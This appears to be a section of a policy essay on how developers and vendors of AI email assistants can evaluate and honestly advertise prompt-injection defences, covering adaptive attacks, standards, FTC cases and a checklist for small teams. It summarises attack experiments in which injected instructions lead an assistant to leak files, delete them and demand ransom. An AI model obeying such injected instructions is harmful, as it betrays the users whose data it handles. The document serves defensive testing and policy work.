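Averages can hide how much harm the successful attacks would do and how much a firm could lose in a bad year. CAISI attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but far more often on some tasks than on others. A developer should therefore multiply each task's success rate by the loss it would cause and add the results to get the expected loss. But losses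 in a single year can be much higher than expected, so a small firm that could not survive one $200,000 leak should not accept the risk just because the expected loss is low.

In this example, the drafting version needs a simple test of the model and a serious test of its users. The version that can send only to the address book mainly needs a review of the code and the ways an attacker could get into the address book. The version that can send to anyone needs tests by experts who know the design and independent repetition of those tests, with the upper end of the interval below the break-even rate.

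### Existing standards and proposals

Several organisations have proposed parts of such a scheme. None of the proposals below sets a success rate at which a company may deploy an assistant.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Adaptive automated attacks, plus human attackers who know the defence | Recommendations by researchers |
| NIST's taxonomy | Shared terms, and adversarial testing of new mitigations | 2025 edition published; comments on a new draft close on 18 December |
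| CAISI's work on agents | Attacks suited to the model, repeated attempts and results for each task | Published experiments and a request for information |
| OWASP's testing and verification standards | Test procedures and a list of checkable requirements | Voluntary community documents |
| Safety cases | A written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Established in some hazardous industries; mostly voluntary for applications of language models |

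Nasr and colleagues advise people who design defences to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since designers are often in the best position to find its weaknesses, and to release it in a form that others can easily attack. They also ask AI companies to give human testers the details of every defence in the system. These recommendations match the upper part of the evidence scale. But they concern whether a defence is robust, and a company may reasonably deploy one that is not if little depends on it.

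NIST also expects the people who propose a mitigation to try to break it. It recommends measuring security and usefulness together, and warns that tests may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can do. But NIST deliberately left out of its taxonomy how organisations should use this evidence to decide whether to use a system. So if a vendor advertises that a product "follows the NIST taxonomy", buyers learn which terms the vendor uses but not how secure the product is.

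On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents. The draft is meant to inform later standards and practice guides, so companies cannot yet use it for certification. NIST had also asked for evidence on this subject in January, and the answers may inform CAISI's technical guidelines and its methods for measuring the security of agents (Federal Register, 2026).

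Guidance on a related subject may not cover prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test very capable agents, such as keeping evidence and notifying the government. It defines a control incident as one in which the agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor "any adversarial source" told it to take. An email assistant that leaks a forecast because of instructions in a stranger's email would fall outside this definition, although some of the practices would help.

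OWASP's AI Testing Guide describes tests that a developer can carry out, while its AI Security Verification Standard lists requirements that a reviewer can check. Such lists are useful because they turn vague advice into specific questions, but a measure can be present and still fail. For example, the weak filter in OWASP's cheat sheet would satisfy a requirement to screen incoming text for injections. A requirement to publish the result of an adaptive test would be harder to satisfy with a poor filter.

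A safety case comes closest to what the email assistant's developer needs, because it starts with a particular use. The developer might claim that the assistant will not send confidential figures to strangers, then divide this claim into smaller ones, such as the assumptions behind the address-book rule, and give evidence for each. A reviewer can challenge the weakest part of the argument and can notice a missing part more easily than in a long list of measures.

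Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe. A safety case for an email assistant would need a reviewer who gains nothing from approving it.

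### Legal duties to support a claim

US advertising law already requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. Under a 1980s policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, a company that says "tests prove" must have the tests. For other claims, the evidence required depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of obtaining evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

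Research on adaptive attacks could therefore gain some legal weight. If experts agree that a static test cannot support a claim of robustness, a vendor will find it harder to defend the test as a reasonable basis for that claim. This is an inference from the general policy, and the FTC cases described below did not involve prompt injection.

Vague praise such as "the world's most advanced prompt defense solution" may escape the requirement if buyers would not take it as a statement of fact. A numerical claim is less likely to escape it. In 2012, after a study of advertisements for windows, the FTC advised advertisers who claim savings of "up to" a certain amount to make sure that customers are likely to achieve the maximum under normal circumstances. AWS's "up to 88%" raises the same problem, although its customers are developers and may read the claim more sceptically than a homeowner would.

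The FTC has brought several cases against sellers of AI products for detection or security:

| Company and product | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners for schools and other venues (2024) | The company overstated how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items | A settlement that bans unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts |
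| IntelliVision, facial recognition (2024) | Among other things, it lacked adequate evidence that photos or videos could not trick its software | A settlement that requires competent and reliable testing before such claims |
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text (2025) | It advertised 98% accuracy, but the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text | A settlement that requires evidence for claims about accuracy |

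All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The IntelliVision case is the most relevant to guardrails, because it concerned a claim about people who try to deceive the software. The Workado case resembles a common problem with static tests because, according to the FTC, the company had trained its detector for academic writing but also sold it for other kinds of text.

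The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI is at a much earlier stage. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported it on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not known about. Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News also covered the subpoenas in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October, the agency demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A subpoena compels a company to provide information, but it is neither an accusation nor a finding that the company misled anyone.

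Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states sued in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The alleged harms include delusions, dangerous medical advice and suicide, so the suits do not concern attackers who inject instructions. The suits could still matter to vendors of guardrails if a court decides how much evidence a company needs before it calls an AI product "safe".

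### Cost, secrecy and expiry

Adaptive testing is expensive, and NIST acknowledges that it is often difficult and time-consuming. Developers can keep the cost in proportion to the possible loss. In the example above, the company had good reason to pay for an adaptive test before letting the assistant write to anyone, but no reason to pay for one before letting it write drafts. A vendor can also spread the cost of one thorough test over thousands of customers, who then only have to test what is specific to their own application, such as its tools and permissions.

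No test is complete, but an incomplete test can still show that a defence is too weak. It can also rule out many easy attacks, and NIST notes that a successful attack may then require more effort than some attackers are willing or able to make. Incompleteness is a decisive objection only to the claim that a product is secure because it passed a test.

The model claim contains no attack text and describes known failures only in general terms, which should ease any worry vendors have that disclosure helps attackers. A vendor can share the actual attacks privately with affected companies and give them time to respond. Nasr and colleagues considered the risk of others misusing their methods, but judged that silence would be more dangerous because people would keep deploying defences that only appear robust. The companies that run the tested services also knew about their contest.

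The objection that results expire is correct, since Spotlighting had different effects on three models. A claim should therefore lapse when the version it describes is replaced. After each update, the developer can quickly rerun the old attacks to detect new weaknesses, and should repeat the adaptive test after a major change. Passing the old attacks is only a static result, and the new model may still have weaknesses that the old one lacked. A rule such as the address-book limit does not need retesting when the model changes, as long as the code around the model stays the same.

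Vendors will also optimise for any published standard. If customers ask for a low attack success rate on AgentDojo, vendors will train their models on attacks that resemble AgentDojo's. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their attacks in this way. CAISI's experts held back some tasks to test their finished attacks, and evaluators of defences can likewise withhold some attacks from the developer. Changing testers each year also helps, because each team tends to look for the weaknesses it knows. A fixed pass mark makes the problem worse, because a vendor has little reason to look for further attacks once its product has passed. The one-paragraph claim has no pass mark, but a vendor could still choose an easy set of scenarios, which is why independent repetition ranks so high on the scale.

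### What a small team can do now

A team of three people cannot hire eight experts for every release. It can do the following within a week or two:

1. Write the claim first. The team fills in the one-paragraph form for its assistant and puts "not tested" wherever it has no result. The gaps usually show which permission is hardest to justify.
2. Remove that permission or restrict it in code, and test the restriction like any other software, including with odd inputs such as two recipients in one field.
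3. Have somebody who knows the design spend a day or two attacking a copy of the assistant. This is cheap, and one success is enough to refute a claim of security. If the attempts fail, the team can report only that one informed person failed in two days.
4. Run public attacks several times each. CAISI has released its improved version of AgentDojo, and NIST lists the free tools Garak and PyRIT. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.
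5. Run the filter on a few hundred of the team's own ordinary emails and count how many it withholds.
6. Record failed tool calls and have somebody look at them. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack on the real system, so a series of failures may reveal them before they succeed.
7. Ask each vendor for the same paragraph, and treat every missing part as untested.

The team still lacks expert attackers and an independent repetition of its tests. It should therefore tell its customers what it tested and what the code prevents, without calling the assistant "robust" or "secure". If it offers unattended sending at all, it should restrict the recipients in code.
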